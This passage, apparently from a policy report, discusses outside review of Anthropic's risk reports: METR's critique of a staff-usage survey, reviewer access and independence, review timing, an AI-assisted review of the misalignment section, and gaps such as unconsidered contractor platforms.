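Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because it had a small sample and coarse questions, and earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating of very low risk if this had been the only evidence. It accepted the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any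 key field.

The record should include both METR's agreement and its criticism, because readers could conclude from the agreement alone that Anthropic had made its case, or from the criticism alone that METR thought the risk was higher. When responding to a review, the developer should therefore state which criticisms led to new evidence, which led to a correction and which it rejected.

METR could examine more than the published text because Anthropic had given it additional private material. An outside review of a biological assessment would need similar access and reviewers who understand both biology and AI testing. Anthropic allows different specialists to review different sections. It excludes people with financial interests in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and avoids organisations whose success depends entirely on working with AI companies like itself.

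However, the policy requires a full outside review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Crossing CB-1 or CB-2 does not trigger this requirement. Anthropic's oversight trust can ask for a review in other cases, but The Next Web reported in August that it had not done so. MCNAIR wants an outside review of the CB-2 evidence. Its *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also calls for new CB-2 tests and notes that the latest automated one dated from May.

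Timing also limits what a review can achieve. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report before it goes to the board and the trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. Their criticism can arrive too late to affect a release, though it may improve the next report. Anthropic hopes to complete outside reviews before the board and the trust consider a report.

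In August, Anthropic also tried a much faster check, giving Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and asking it to look for omissions and excessive redactions in the report's misalignment section. The review took 24 minutes. According to The Next Web, it described one passage as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and argued that Anthropic could have published a general description of one redacted incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without fully addressing them. Such a review can search more material than a person could read in that time, but it isn't independent, because Anthropic trained the reviewer and the review concerned Anthropic's own models.

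Reviewing a finished report also can't reliably reveal what its writers didn't know. In February Anthropic had not considered its contractor platforms, so even an excellent reviewer might have found nothing in the text to question. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to require independent audits and evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to employees'. An evaluator who could send test prompts through the contractor platforms would have had a better chance of finding the missing filters than someone who could only read the report.
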